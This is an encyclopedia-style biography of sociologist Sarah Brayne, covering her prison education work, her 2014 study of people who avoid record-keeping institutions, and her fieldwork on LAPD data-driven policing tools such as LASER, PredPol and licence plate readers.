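# Sarah Brayne, sociologist of data-driven policing

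## Training, university posts and honours

Sarah Brayne is a sociologist who studies how institutions collect and use data about people, and how this affects social inequality. For her book *Predict and Surveil* (2020), she did fieldwork inside the Los Angeles Police Department. A 2014 article examined people who avoid hospitals, banks and other institutions that keep formal records after contact with the police or the courts. She is an associate professor of sociology at Stanford University. She taught at the University of Texas at Austin until 2024, and older profiles still list her there.

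Her specialities include the sociology of law and crime, health and medicine, race, inequality and information technology, according to Stanford University's *Sarah Brayne*. She is also an affiliate of the Stanford Center on Poverty and Inequality, whose *Sarah Brayne* also lists punishment and organisations. Depending on the question, she uses either statistics or interviews and observation.

Surveillance here means collecting, recording and classifying information about people in order to govern or influence what they do. It includes cameras and wiretaps, but also a school's attendance register if the school uses it to pursue truants. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police can act beforehand. For example, a department might send a patrol car to a block where burglaries have clustered, before anyone reports a new one.

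Discretion is an official's freedom to choose whom to stop, what to record and how to act within the rules. In the summary of a talk for Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas, Brayne argued that data-driven policing moves discretion to earlier and less visible stages of police work. For example, an officer uses discretion when deciding what to write on a form, long before anyone searches the record. Brayne disagrees with supporters of data-driven policing who hope it will take some discretion away from biased officers.

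### Education and appointments

Brayne was in the class of 2003 at York House School in Vancouver and took a BA in sociology at the University of British Columbia. She had planned to become a lawyer, but a friend persuaded her to try a sociology class. Courses on the criminal justice system then convinced her that she would rather study the law than practise it, she told Slavinski, a doctoral student who interviewed her when she arrived in Texas. She took an MA at Princeton, then a PhD there in sociology and social policy. The subject of the book dates from her dissertation, which examined how the LAPD used predictive analytics and what new surveillance practices meant for law and inequality.

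After Princeton, she held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research New England, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Sarah Brayne, PhD*. She worked there in the Social Media Collective, a group that studies technology in its social setting. In its *book launch* (2020), the group presented *Predict and Surveil* as the work of one of its former postdocs.

Brayne then joined the University of Texas at Austin as an assistant professor. She was there by 2017, when *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne 2017) listed Austin as her affiliation. She told Slavinski that she had wanted a large department with varied interests, and that after the book she planned to study how algorithms change surveillance outside policing, in fields such as health care and immigration.

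At Texas she also belonged to the Population Research Center, first as a faculty research associate and later as a faculty scholar. Strauss Center's *Brayne's Book Discussed in Recent Intercept Article* (2021) also lists her as a Distinguished Scholar at the center, which is part of the university. She was still an assistant professor in May 2021, according to the American Bar Foundation's *Law & Social Inquiry Affiliated Scholars Recognized with Law and Society Association* (2021), and was promoted to associate professor before she left Austin. On 10 July 2024, Brayne announced on Bluesky that she would start at Stanford that summer.

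### Publications, prizes and funding

Her main publications are few and closely related:

- 2014: "Surveillance and System Avoidance", in the *American Sociological Review*, on people who avoid record-keeping institutions.
- 2017: "Big Data Surveillance: The Case of Policing", in the same journal, from the LAPD fieldwork.
- 2020: "Technologies of Crime Prediction: The Reception of Algorithms in Policing and Criminal Courts", in *Social Problems*, with the sociologist Angèle Christin.
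- 2020: *Predict and Surveil: Data, Discretion, and the Future of Policing*, from Oxford University Press.

She has also written for *Law & Social Inquiry* and the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, according to the Strauss Center's *Sarah Brayne*. The Population Research Center issued a short summary of her policing research, *The Emergence of Big Data Policing*.

Two specialist sections of the American Sociological Association have given Brayne awards, which short biographies tend to credit simply to the association. The Section on Crime, Law, and Deviance gave her its Distinguished Student Paper Award twice while she was at Princeton, in 2012 and 2016. The association's list has no title for the 2012 paper. The 2016 award went to "Stratified Surveillance: Policing in the Age of Big Data", which was probably a forerunner of the 2017 article, judging by its title and date.

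The other honours came from the American Sociological Association's Section on Communication, Information Technologies, and Media Sociology. In 2021 the section gave "Technologies of Crime Prediction", by Brayne and Christin, an honourable mention for its Paper Award. In 2022 it gave its Book Award jointly to *Predict and Surveil* and Allissa V. Richardson's *Bearing Witness While Black*.

The book also received an honourable mention in the Law and Society Association's 2021 Herbert Jacob Book Prize, which is open to books from all areas of law and society scholarship except legal history. The prize went to Arzoo Osanloo's *Forgiveness Work*, on mercy and victims' rights in Iran, and the other honourable mention to Sarah Esther Lageson's *Digital Punishment*, which also concerns data in criminal justice. According to the Law and Society Association's *Sarah Brayne*, which does not give the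 award's name or year, the American Society of Criminology has also recognised Brayne's work.

*Sarah Brayne '03*, a note on her career from her old school, York House School, lists funding from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council, a Canadian government agency, and the Horowitz Foundation for Social Policy. The Law and Society Association lists her on its 2024 board of trustees, and in 2021 she sat on the board of *Law & Social Inquiry*, a journal of the American Bar Foundation.

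### The Texas Prison Education Initiative

Brayne has volunteered as a teacher in prisons since 2012, starting with sociology classes in New Jersey state prisons while she was at Princeton. She hoped to continue in Texas, and in the interview with Slavinski she asked interested readers to contact her. But the university had no prison programme for her to join (Watson 2023, *Bringing the Liberal Arts to Texas Prisons*). The Texas Prison Education Initiative, which dates from 2017, met this need.

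Accounts differ on whether Brayne founded or co-founded the Texas Prison Education Initiative. Reshanov (2019), in *A Different Kind of Prison Sentence*, calls her the founder and says Lindsay Bing, then a graduate student in sociology, helped her design it. The Strauss Center and the Law and Society Association also call Brayne the founder. But the initiative itself, in *Our Team*, names both women as co-founders, and Brayne's biography in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Sarah Brayne* also says she co-founded it. Watson adds a third co-founder, Armando Tellez, who was one of the instructors on the first day of class. "Co-founder" is the better word for Brayne, since the organisation itself gives Bing the same title, while the evidence for Tellez comes from Watson's article. Bing had already worked on debating in New York prisons through programmes run by Cornell and Bard College.

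The Texas Prison Education Initiative began teaching in 2018 with the university's introduction to sociology, at the Gardner Betts juvenile centre in Austin. According to its appeal for donations, an agreement with the university's extension office let students earn credit that they could transfer to a degree elsewhere. The initiative expanded to a women's prison in Lockhart, south of Austin, in early 2019.

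The courses were planned from the start to carry college credit, be free for students and cover the liberal arts. Most prison education is vocational, but Brayne gave Reshanov two reasons for choosing the liberal arts. The law bars people with criminal records from many of the trades that prisons teach, so vocational training often doesn't lead to a job. Some of the students may also never leave prison. Job training is of little use to them, but a class can still offer intellectual stimulation and some community.

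Most students have no computer and few have a decent library. A lockdown can cancel a class after the instructor has driven an hour to get there, and a student in solitary confinement may miss several weeks. Demand is still high. Brayne told Watson that 170 people came to one placement exam after the prison had told the organisers to expect 20 or 30.

Funding limits the programme, which in early 2023 relied almost entirely on individual donations of $5 to $5,000. Course fees were $125 per student for a semester, and a class of 20 cost $3,500 including all fees and materials. Instructors worked unpaid. The Mellon Foundation, a large American funder of the humanities, was about to fund Spanish-language teaching through a grant.

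By then some 230 students had taken part in more than 40 classes. The Texas Prison Education Initiative now says it has enrolled over 1,000 students since 2018, with more than 100 academics and graduate students from the university among its volunteers. That would be very fast growth in about three years. Part of the increase may come from how students are counted, since the newer total includes pre-college and enrichment courses and may count returning students more than once. Classes now take place only at the Lockhart prison. Brayne has handed over the direction of the initiative to Miriam Schoenfield, a philosopher at Texas.

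Some people object that prisoners should not get a free education when law-abiding students borrow money to pay for theirs, and corrections officers have asked Brayne why she spends her time on this group. She answers that "everyone deserves access to an education", though that principle does not settle who should come first when places are scarce. She also told Watson that the students come overwhelmingly from poor communities and are mostly Black or brown, and that many never had a chance at a good college before prison. On that view, the courses are not charity because they make up for an earlier exclusion.

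Another argument for such programmes is that they reduce reoffending, and Reshanov cites evidence that prison education in general does so. In 2019 Brayne had not yet tracked her own programme's results but hoped to do so later. She prefers to keep her research separate from her teaching so that students do not feel like subjects of an experiment. That is reasonable for a scholar of surveillance, but it makes the programme's effects harder to measure.

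### Research on ageing in the criminal legal system

At Stanford, Brayne now studies ageing among people who have dealings with police, courts and prisons. She combines qualitative and quantitative data to examine whether involvement in the criminal legal system affects health, ageing and death, and whether these in turn affect involvement in the system.

Research on prison and health needs to consider effects in both directions. If former prisoners die younger than other people of the same age and sex, prison may have damaged their health. But illness, addiction or poverty could equally have come first and made both arrest and early death more likely. Comparing death rates cannot separate these explanations, because it covers only the end of people's lives. A researcher needs to know who was already ill before their first arrest and what happened to them afterwards, which is a reason to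 study the whole course of a life. Interviews can also help show how a prison term or a criminal record changes the way a person deals with illness.

In the project, Brayne also returns to medicine, one of the fields in her 2014 article. If people with a criminal record stay away from hospitals because hospitals keep records, they may go without treatment for years, and the damage would show most in old age.

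## The 2014 study of people who avoid record-keeping institutions

In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), which she wrote at Princeton, Brayne tested whether people who have had contact with the police or the courts avoid institutions that keep formal records and so could put them "in the system". She coined the term "system avoidance" for this behaviour. People do it because they fear that the authorities could use the records to watch or find them.

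Many Americans could have this fear. Excluding routine traffic stops, police stopped 5.5 million people in 2008 and released most of them without charge. About 47 million Americans, a quarter of all adults, had a criminal record. Black, Latino and poor Americans have more contact with the criminal justice system than others, so if that contact drives people away from doctors and banks, it adds to these groups' existing disadvantages.

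Earlier researchers had described the fear in interviews. O'Brien, for example, found in 2008 that welfare recipients avoided banks because they thought caseworkers could see their accounts, even in states that did not ask for bank records. The fear was sometimes justified. In Operation Talon, people with outstanding warrants got a phone call about a bonus or a problem with their food stamps, and an officer arrested them when they came to the welfare office. The programme led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006. But nobody had checked whether avoidance showed up in a national sample.

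### Surveilling and non-surveilling institutions

A surveilling institution, in Brayne's sense, must keep formal records on individuals, usually by law. Her examples are hospitals, banks, schools and employers. A hospital needs a patient's identity to bill an insurer, and an employer needs a worker's papers for tax. Churches and volunteer groups may keep some records, but people can take part without appearing in them.

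Brayne used this contrast to test two rival explanations. Bad experiences with the police may make people distrust all institutions. Or the same traits, such as impulsiveness, may lead people both to break the law and to form few ties. If either explanation were right, people with police contact would also volunteer less and join fewer religious groups. If they avoid only the institutions that keep records, fear of records becomes a more likely reason.

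### Data and methods

Most of the data came from Add Health, a national survey that has followed American adolescents since the mid-1990s. Brayne used the third wave (n = 15,170), when respondents were 18 to 26, and the fourth, when they were 24 to 34. She added a second national survey, the NLSY97, because the fourth wave of Add Health had no question on bank accounts. She gives the NLSY97 sample size as 8,894 in the abstract and 8,984 in the data section, apparently because two digits were swapped.

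She sorted respondents by their most serious contact with the criminal justice system. In the third wave, 80.5 percent had none. Police had stopped and questioned 8.5 percent without ever arresting them, 5.1 percent had been arrested but never convicted, 4.7 percent had been convicted but had never served time, and 1.2 percent (184 people) had been in prison or jail.

The outcomes were yes-or-no measures. Respondents said whether they had gone without medical care in the past year when they thought they needed it, whether they lacked a checking account, and whether they were neither in school nor working. Brayne left women with a young child at home out of the last measure. She compared these outcomes with unpaid volunteer work and religious activities for young adults, such as Bible classes and choirs.

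Her models controlled for age, sex, race, education, family background and many other factors. Add Health has unusually detailed reports of respondents' own behaviour, so she could also control for drug use, drug selling, theft, violence, gang membership and impulsiveness. Without these controls, comparing people with and without an arrest would partly mean comparing people who do and do not break the law.

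### Results

Brayne reports most results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 in the table means people with contact were more likely to be missing from the institution than people without it. An asterisk marks statistically significant results at the 5 percent level.

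| Outcome | Any contact | Stopped | Arrested | Convicted | Incarcerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went without needed medical care | 1.31* | 1.33* | 1.29* | 1.33* | 1.10 |
| No bank account | 1.19* | 0.94 | 1.29* | 1.54* | 1.51* |
| Neither in school nor work | 1.31* | 1.20 | 1.30* | 1.30* | 2.18* |
| No volunteering | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| No religious group | 1.08 | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

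People with any contact had 31 percent higher odds of going without care, but Pacific Standard's *The Secret Cost of a Surveillance Society* reported that they were 31 percent more likely to do so, which overstates the difference. If 22 percent of people without contact go without care, an odds ratio of 1.31 implies about 27 percent among similar people with contact.

Brayne's percentages are further apart than the odds ratios in her table imply, though in a model of this kind the two should agree. With the other variables at their averages, she gives 22 and 30 percent for medical care, which imply an odds ratio of about 1.5. Her percentages for bank accounts (26 and 34) and for school or work (9 and 14) also imply larger odds ratios than those in the table. From the same baselines, the table's odds ratios imply smaller but still meaningful gaps of roughly five percentage points for medical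 care, three for bank accounts, and two and a half for school or work.

The first column fits the theory well, but the others fit it less closely. Brayne had expected avoidance to grow with the seriousness of the contact, but she found little evidence that it did. A police stop did not predict lacking a bank account, and incarceration did not significantly predict going without care. She concludes that the seriousness of the contact may matter less than whether it happened at all. The result for the incarcerated may instead reflect the small sample, since 184 people are too few for a precise estimate. The same caution applies to religious groups, where the figure for the incarcerated is 1.41. That figure is not statistically significant, but this does not show that former prisoners take part as much as anyone else.

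### Matching and change over time

Brayne then tried two stricter comparisons. One was propensity score matching, which uses people's background and behaviour to estimate their probability of having contact, then pairs those who had contact with others who were about equally likely to have it but did not. Brayne counted only arrest, conviction and incarceration as contact here. In the matched sample, 41 percent of people with contact had no bank account, against 30 percent of their matches. The gap was about 4 percentage points for medical care and 3 for school or work. These three gaps were statistically significant, but those for volunteering and religious groups were not.

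She also ran regressions weighted by the same probabilities. In these, the odds ratio was 1.19 for going without medical care and 1.18 for not joining a religious group. Only the first is statistically significant, but the estimates are nearly the same, so the contrast between types of institution is weaker than it looks. The result for volunteering, an odds ratio of 0.95, fits her argument better.

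The fixed-effects models are more persuasive because they compare each person with the same person at another time, which controls for anything stable about them, such as temperament or upbringing. People who went from no contact with the criminal justice system to some contact had 48 percent higher odds of going without needed medical care, 90 percent higher odds of having no bank account and 41 percent higher odds of having no job. In these models, unlike the earlier ones, incarceration predicted going without care, with an odds ratio of 1.59. Volunteering and religious activity did not change significantly.

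However, a fixed-effects model does not by itself account for characteristics that change over time. Someone may lose a job, run short of money and then steal, in which case the hardship led to the arrest rather than the reverse. Brayne reran the analysis controlling for several characteristics that change, and separately by level of drug and alcohol use, and got similar results for medical care.

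### Avoidance or exclusion

The surveys measured whether people took part in institutions, so Brayne had to infer why some did not. A man without a job may be hiding from the police, or employers may have turned him down because of his record. Pacific Standard also raised discrimination as an explanation. The comparison with churches does not help much in telling these explanations apart, because a church choir seldom checks anyone's record and is easy to join.

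Brayne responds that doctors cannot refuse patients because of a criminal record and that they regularly treat people in custody. Her models of medical care also control for health and insurance. She adds that poor credit does not stop anyone from opening a bank account, and that the only convictions that can are those related to fraud. Since people without jobs often lack accounts, she repeated the fixed-effects analysis with people who had a job in both periods, and the result held.

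Brayne acknowledges that employment is the hardest case, because other research shows that a criminal record is a serious barrier to getting a job. She points to people with an arrest but no conviction, who have no criminal record in the usual sense yet were also more often out of school and work. But employers can find some arrest records online. She would have preferred to study people whom the police had only stopped, but the fourth wave had no question about stops.

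The third wave identified people who had been stopped by police but not arrested, which allows a rough check on whether people avoid institutions or are excluded from them. Exclusion is least plausible for this group, because a bank or an employer has little reason to reject someone over a stop without an arrest. These people went without medical care more often than people with no criminal justice contact. But they were no more likely to lack a bank account, and the difference for school or work was not significant. The case for avoidance is therefore stronger for medical care than for banking or jobs.

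Brayne found no link between criminal justice contact and receiving food stamps. This is another difficulty for her argument, because welfare offices keep detailed records and Operation Talon gave people a concrete reason to fear them. She suggests that public assistance may work differently from other surveilling institutions. Perhaps people who need the money put up with the risk.

Brayne accepts that her data do not allow a direct test of motive. She adds that avoidance and exclusion may operate together, and that both cut people off from institutions they need. But the two problems need different remedies. She proposes "safe harbors", where using a service would not expose anyone to arrest, so that a parent could take a child to hospital without worrying about the police. This would help people who stay away out of fear, but not people whom employers refuse to hire.

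### The dispute over Alice Goffman's fieldwork

For evidence of why people avoided these institutions, Brayne relied heavily on the work of Alice Goffman, a sociologist who spent six years with a group of young men in a Philadelphia neighbourhood. Goffman reported in 2009 that wanted men stayed away from hospitals, even for the birth of their children. She also reported, based on an interview with two officers, that police routinely ran the names on hospital admission records when they brought someone to the emergency room. Brayne cited this as a sign that the men's fear was justified.

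Steven Lubet, a law professor at Northwestern, later challenged the hospital story and other parts of Goffman's book *On the Run*. According to Philadelphia Magazine's *Alice Goffman's Book on "Fugitive Life" in Philly Under Attack*, a police spokesman called the idea absurd. James Forman of Yale Law School asked defence lawyers in three cities and found nobody who knew of a case. The magazine found arrests at hospitals elsewhere, usually after a tip, but little evidence of a standard practice beyond Goffman's account. She had destroyed her notes to protect the people in them. Her university considered the misconduct claims and found them without merit.

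The law does not settle whether the checks happened. The Faculty Lounge's *Goffman debunked again* (2015) argued that giving police patient information would violate HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy. Goffman, in *A Reply to Professor Lubet's Critique*, answered that HIPAA protects patients, not visitors, and that police sometimes do what the law forbids. Reason's *Is On the Run Flawed Sociology or Interesting Impressionistic Journalism?* also noted that the checks could be an unofficial practice. Even Savage Minds (2015), an anthropology blog that described Goffman as more or less vindicated, listed the hospital claim as unresolved.

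Doubts about Goffman's account of hospitals do not change Brayne's odds ratios, which come from the surveys. Her theory also does not require police to search hospital lists, since people may avoid a hospital because of a rumour. O'Brien's welfare recipients, for example, avoided banks because they feared checks that their states did not make. But anyone who doubts Goffman's account has less direct evidence that fear explains the gap in medical care.

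Other interviews provide some of what the 2014 study lacks. In *Linking Criminal Justice-Involved Individuals to HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis*, a study of access to HIV prevention, people said they hesitated to give jail staff their real contact details because the police might use the information to track them. Staff then struggled to reach them with test results. *Insidious systems*, a review of research on Black youth in Canada, describes caregivers in Nova Scotia who blamed avoidance of health care on fear of police involvement.

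### Later tests of the idea

Researchers have since applied system avoidance to other groups and institutions. Haskins and Jacobsen (2017) studied parents in *Schools as surveilling institutions?*. According to Chalkbeat's *A new study helps explain why parents who were once in prison*, fathers who had been in prison were less involved in their children's schools, while any effect on mothers was neither clear nor significant. Haskins and Jacobsen thought fear of surveillance might help explain the finding, but said the exact reason was unclear.

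Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, used Add Health data again and found avoidance among men of all races. They also found that men of colour with criminal justice contact were more likely to volunteer than white men with such contact. According to The Society Pages' summary of the study, people the police had stopped were more likely to attend political rallies or contact officials. This supports Brayne's view that contact does not simply make people withdraw from public life.

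Using data on 12,016 Add Health respondents, Carbonaro (2022) found in *System avoidance and social isolation* that avoidance may be an important link between police stops and poor health. Loneliness also explained some of the association. Women were more likely than men to show both avoidance and poor health after police contact. These results extend Brayne's but are not an independent check on them, because all three studies use the same survey.

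Work on other groups suggests that people are more selective than "avoidance" implies. Mothers under investigation by child protective services often cannot stay away from officials, and trying to may count against them. *It's two separate systems that … keep you under a thumb*, a study of debt in the child support and criminal systems, describes their alternative as "selective visibility", in which they take part but hide hardships that might lead the state to intervene. In an article for the American Sociological Association, Asad, a sociologist at Stanford, describes a similar pattern among undocumented immigrants, who evade institutions that may punish them and engage with those that may reward them. This selectivity could also help explain Brayne's result for food stamps.

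In *Spatial and Temporal Contexts of Formal Social Control and System Involvement*, Asad and Baer-Bositis (2025) then tested the idea on Latinos, using different data. They combined a national survey of how people spend their time with figures on immigration policing, meaning state and local police arrests of noncitizens whom federal officers want to deport. In states and years with more of this policing, Latinos were less likely to report any involvement in medical, financial, work or educational institutions. Those who stayed involved spent as much time there as before.

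The decline appeared in work among noncitizens and in education among Latinos born in the United States, who cannot be deported. Asad and Baer-Bositis compared places and years, so they could not tell whether any given person had stayed away out of fear. They call for surveying people about why they do or do not take part, which would help distinguish avoidance from discrimination and exclusion.

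## Inside the Los Angeles Police Department, 2013 to 2017

Brayne began studying the police after her research on people who avoid official records. Sociologists had mostly written about life under surveillance, and few had watched officers at work since data analysis became routine, partly because police departments seldom give researchers enough access. In "Big Data Surveillance: The Case of Policing" (2017), Brayne describes five changes she saw inside the LAPD and ranks them by how much they altered police work. In her view, scoring people and predicting where crime will occur mostly quantified existing practices, and automatic alerts were a moderate change. She considers the other two changes transformative. Police databases came to include people who had never dealt with the police, and officers could search records that other institutions had collected for their own purposes.

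### Fieldwork

Brayne did the fieldwork between March 2013 and August 2015. She told The Daily Texan, the student newspaper in Austin, that she moved to Los Angeles and began with interviews before going on to observation. She interviewed or observed 75 people, including patrol officers, detectives, civilian analysts and employees of technology companies, and interviewed 31 of them again, up to five times each. She also rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, and sat with analysts as they answered detectives' requests.

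Outside the department, Brayne interviewed staff at the county sheriff's department, Palantir, PredPol, and the regional fusion center, where local and federal agencies pool intelligence. At trade conferences, she saw sales staff demonstrate a military use of their software and ask whether the police would like something similar. This was more common than the exchange she had expected, in which police described a problem and asked whether a product could solve it.

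LAPD divisions adopted the tools at different times, which helped Brayne see what the tools changed. One division in the San Fernando Valley began using PredPol in 2012, and nine others had followed by March 2015. She could visit some divisions before and after they adopted a tool, instead of relying only on officers' memories. But captains had a lot of freedom in the early years, and the first to adopt were enthusiasts, so their divisions may have differed in other ways too.

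Brayne chose the LAPD because it was ahead of most departments in data analysis and might show where others were heading. She gives three reasons for its lead. First, after the beating of Rodney King and the Rampart corruption scandal, the department operated under a consent decree, a binding court order, from 2001 to 2009. The decree required a database for spotting officers at risk of misconduct and encouraged the department to base other decisions on data. Second, California later made local agencies responsible for supervising many released prisoners. This added about 500 people a month in Los Angeles County, and the agencies wanted to sort them by risk. Third, Palantir's platform was available, and the LAPD began using it in 2011.

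### Risk scores and Operation LASER

Operation LASER began in 2011 with federal money. Its designers assumed that a small number of people commit most violent crime, and wanted police to concentrate on those people. In the division that Brayne describes, three officers and a civilian analyst went through arrest reports, traffic citations and field interview cards every day to rank "chronic offenders". Officers fill out these cards after talking to someone on the street. Each card records the person's name, address, car and gang ties, and has space for whoever was with them.

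The score had five parts:

- 5 points for a violent criminal history
- 5 points for known gang affiliation
- 5 points for a prior arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 1 point for every police contact

Suppose that Ray, an invented man, is on probation and has one handgun arrest, which gives him 10 points. Another man on the list meets all four of the five-point criteria and has 20. Officers recognise Ray from a bulletin and stop him for jaywalking, then stop him the next day for turning without a signal. Each stop produces a card that adds one point, so he now has 12. The cards move him up the list, and officers look hardest for the people at the top. If nobody stops the other man in the meantime, Ray ranks above him after 11 such stops, with 21 points, though Ray has done nothing worse than break traffic rules since the count began.

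One officer gave Brayne similar examples of why he stopped people with high scores. Being on the list was not legal grounds for a stop, so officers relied on minor violations or asked the person for a voluntary conversation. Police watched people more or less closely according to their scores, a practice Brayne calls "stratified surveillance." Some officers told her the department had adopted the point system partly for legal protection, because a ranking looked less like a list of gang members.

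Brayne ranks the score as the smallest change because officers had always watched people they considered dangerous. But the score can still do harm. Only residents of divisions that use the programme get one, and those divisions tend to cover poor, minority neighbourhoods. The score also doesn't show how much of it comes from earlier police decisions.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), an audit by the department's civilian watchdog, gives a narrower rule for the last point. A person got it only for a "quality police contact" in the previous two years, which staff explained as one whose card indicated that a gun was involved. Under that rule, Ray's traffic stops add no points, and he stays at 10. But the department's written guidance never defined "quality", so divisions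 may have counted contacts differently.

### PredPol and the boxes

PredPol rests on the idea that a crime raises the risk of another one nearby. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. At the start of a shift, officers got maps on which the software had marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet, or about 2.3 hectares. Supervisors encouraged them to visit the boxes between calls and log their time there. Officers chose how long to stay and what to do.

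Most patrol officers told Brayne they already knew where the crime was. She thinks they worried that the software would devalue their experience and reduce their independence. One captain countered by asking why the crime was still there if an officer had worked the same streets for ten years and knew exactly where it was.

Officers also believed that the programme put them under more surveillance. Patrol cars had devices that could report their location every five seconds, but officers did not want their managers to track them. The police union resisted, and the devices stayed off. On her first ride-along, Brayne was surprised to see an officer type in his location by hand. The department switched the devices on in its Central Bureau in March 2015, after long negotiations.

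The boxes still influenced some patrols. A sergeant driving back from the station with Brayne went to look at one because he thought its location was odd. But she ranks prediction low because police had been sending patrols to crime hot spots for decades.

Brayne's main worry is a feedback loop. Crime records leave out what nobody reports, and they overrepresent places that police already watch. If forecasts send officers back to those places, the officers record more crime there and the forecasts seem correct. But she notes that such forecasts are least biased for crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft. By 2019 the LAPD used PredPol only for car theft and thefts from vehicles, which weakens this objection for the later years of the programme.

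### Automatic alerts

Officers have to query an ordinary database themselves, for example by looking up a licence plate during a traffic stop, but they can also set up alerts that message them whenever new data meet chosen conditions. A man at the fusion center told Brayne that when preparing to search a house, he drew a boundary around it on a map in Palantir. The system could then notify him of a gun registered next door or an assault warrant down the street.

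Before alerts, police knew where someone was only if they followed the person, received a tip or ran into them. With alerts, one officer can keep track of many people while doing other work. An alert's conditions can also be very broad. A captain gave the example of an alert for robberies of marijuana clinics by a Black man six feet tall, a description that fits many innocent people.

Searches can become evidence. One detective could see how often others had looked up a name in a national system, and he thought people who did nothing wrong would rarely be searched. Brayne objects that the number of searches depends partly on whom police stop, and they stop some groups more than others. She ranks alerts in the middle because dispatchers already broadcast warnings about suspects but automation let police watch far more people.

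### Records on people with no police contact

Licence plate readers are Brayne's main example of dragnet surveillance, which collects data on everyone and not only on people under suspicion. Cameras on patrol cars and at intersections photograph every passing car and record the time and place. Police can compare the plates with a list of stolen cars, but Brayne found that they most often stored the readings for possible use in later investigations.

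A sergeant told her about one such case. Someone had dumped a body near a remote tourist attraction that had a plate reader. During the likely period, the reader recorded three cars, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city south of Los Angeles. Police assumed the Compton car was the most likely to be involved and found that a gang database linked its owner to a rival of the victim's gang. They obtained a warrant, searched the car and arrested a suspect. The case shows the value of stored readings, but it also depended on collecting data about two drivers who apparently had nothing to do with the crime.

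People could also enter police records through someone they knew. Palantir could draw a network around a person with a high score, showing relatives, lovers, housemates and colleagues, with their cars and phone numbers. LAPD and Palantir employees often told Brayne that only people with criminal justice contact were "in the system", but the networks and plate readings also included people without it. This dragnet did not cover everyone equally, because the department put plate readers in areas with more recorded crime, so people who lived or drove there appeared more often.

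### Merged databases

Before Palantir, officers searched separate systems for criminal records, license plates and traffic citations. Palantir let them search these records together, and more than 1,300 people in the region had been trained to use it. The department also obtained data from outside the police, including repossession records, foreclosures, electronic toll data and addresses from utility bills. Staff told Brayne that they were working on adding hospital cameras and customer details from pizza chains.

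Brayne ranks this change highest because it extends police surveillance into other institutions. Los Angeles County, for example, planned to give each person a single identification number that would link their contacts with police, health care, mental health care and child services. Officials wanted to improve services, but such a system could give people with a police record another reason to avoid hospitals, a behaviour she had described in 2014.

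Combining data sources also raises a legal problem. Police may be able to use each source without a warrant, and so may also combine them, but together the sources can reveal details of someone's life that police would once have needed a warrant to learn. Some people inside the department also had doubts, including a civilian employee who told Brayne it was "wishful thinking" to keep collecting data and hope that something good would happen.

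### Limits of the study

Brayne's methods suited her question about how police use these tools, but they could not show whether the tools reduced crime or changed racial disparities in stops and arrests. She studied one department, which she picked because it was unusually advanced. Her argument about inequality combines what she saw in Los Angeles with other researchers' findings on policing and unreported crime.

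Brayne treats the effect on inequality as an open question. She accepts that better data could make officers rely less on stereotypes and could help expose police misconduct. She also points out that the published evaluations, which reported less crime, had authors with a stake in the result. The firm that helped design LASER had evaluated it, and some of PredPol's founders co-wrote the paper on its trial.

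### The audit and the end of LASER and PredPol

The 2019 audit provides some of the missing numbers, though mostly for later years. By then LASER had spread to 16 of the LAPD's 21 areas, and its database listed 637 people. The Office of the Inspector General found that 112 of them had no points, apparently because some areas chose people on officers' recommendations. Two of the eight areas auditors visited did not use the points system. Among people with itemised scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The score therefore often mattered less in practice than the programme's design suggests.

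The audit also bears on the feedback loop, which may have mattered greatly for a few people on the list and little for most. Most had few or no actual contacts with police. When officers tried to find someone, often to check on parole or probation, they failed about 70 percent of the time. Most people had fewer than five "quality" contacts, but several had between 20 and 45, which would add at least as many points as the four original criteria combined. The auditors often could not tell whether a stop had anything to do with LASER, so the figures do not show how often the loop occurred.

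Of the active people on the list, 53 percent were Latino, 31 percent Black and 15 percent white. The Office of the Inspector General found these shares close to those for violent-crime arrests, which were 49, 34 and 12 percent. This suggests that the list added little racial disparity to what was already in the arrests. But arrests also reflect where police look, so the comparison cannot show that the list was fair.

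In January 2019 police cars made 24,247 recorded visits to PredPol boxes, and about 74 percent lasted less than a minute. Many officers were probably driving through. The location with the most visits contained an LAPD building. Because of such problems in the data, the auditors drew no firm conclusion about whether either programme reduced crime.

The LAPD had suspended its list of chronic offenders in August 2018, and Chief Michel Moore abolished it in April 2019. A year later he ended the use of PredPol, citing the pandemic's strain on the budget, although the audit had found that the department received the software free.

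### Licence plate readers in 2026

The two programmes that Brayne considered closest to traditional policing are gone, but plate readers have spread. The department had nearly 2,000 of the cameras, according to Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen*. They send automatic alerts and collect records on people who have had no police contact, so both of these changes have lasted.

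*Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined the cameras' use in August and September 2025. In those two months, alerts helped police recover 337 stolen vehicles and led to 68 stops and 74 arrests, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). The system also wrongly marked 161 vehicles as stolen, about one for every two it helped recover. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* describes the same finding as police improperly investigating 161 people.

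Straight Arrow News links the false alerts to Flock Safety, whose contract with the LAPD expired in July 2026. But Flock operated only 138 of the cameras, and the department said it stopped working with the company because of concern over how the data were used. The Police Commission had already asked in March how Flock's data were stored and shared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD’s relationship with Flock Safety under scrutiny from oversight body* (2026). Immigrant rights groups feared that federal agencies could use the data for immigration enforcement.

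This dispute also concerns data sharing between institutions, but most of Brayne's examples involve police gaining access to records from elsewhere, while these critics worry about who gains access to records made for the police. The dispute does not show how widely the LAPD still uses Palantir, so there is less evidence about the future of the department's merged databases than about its cameras.

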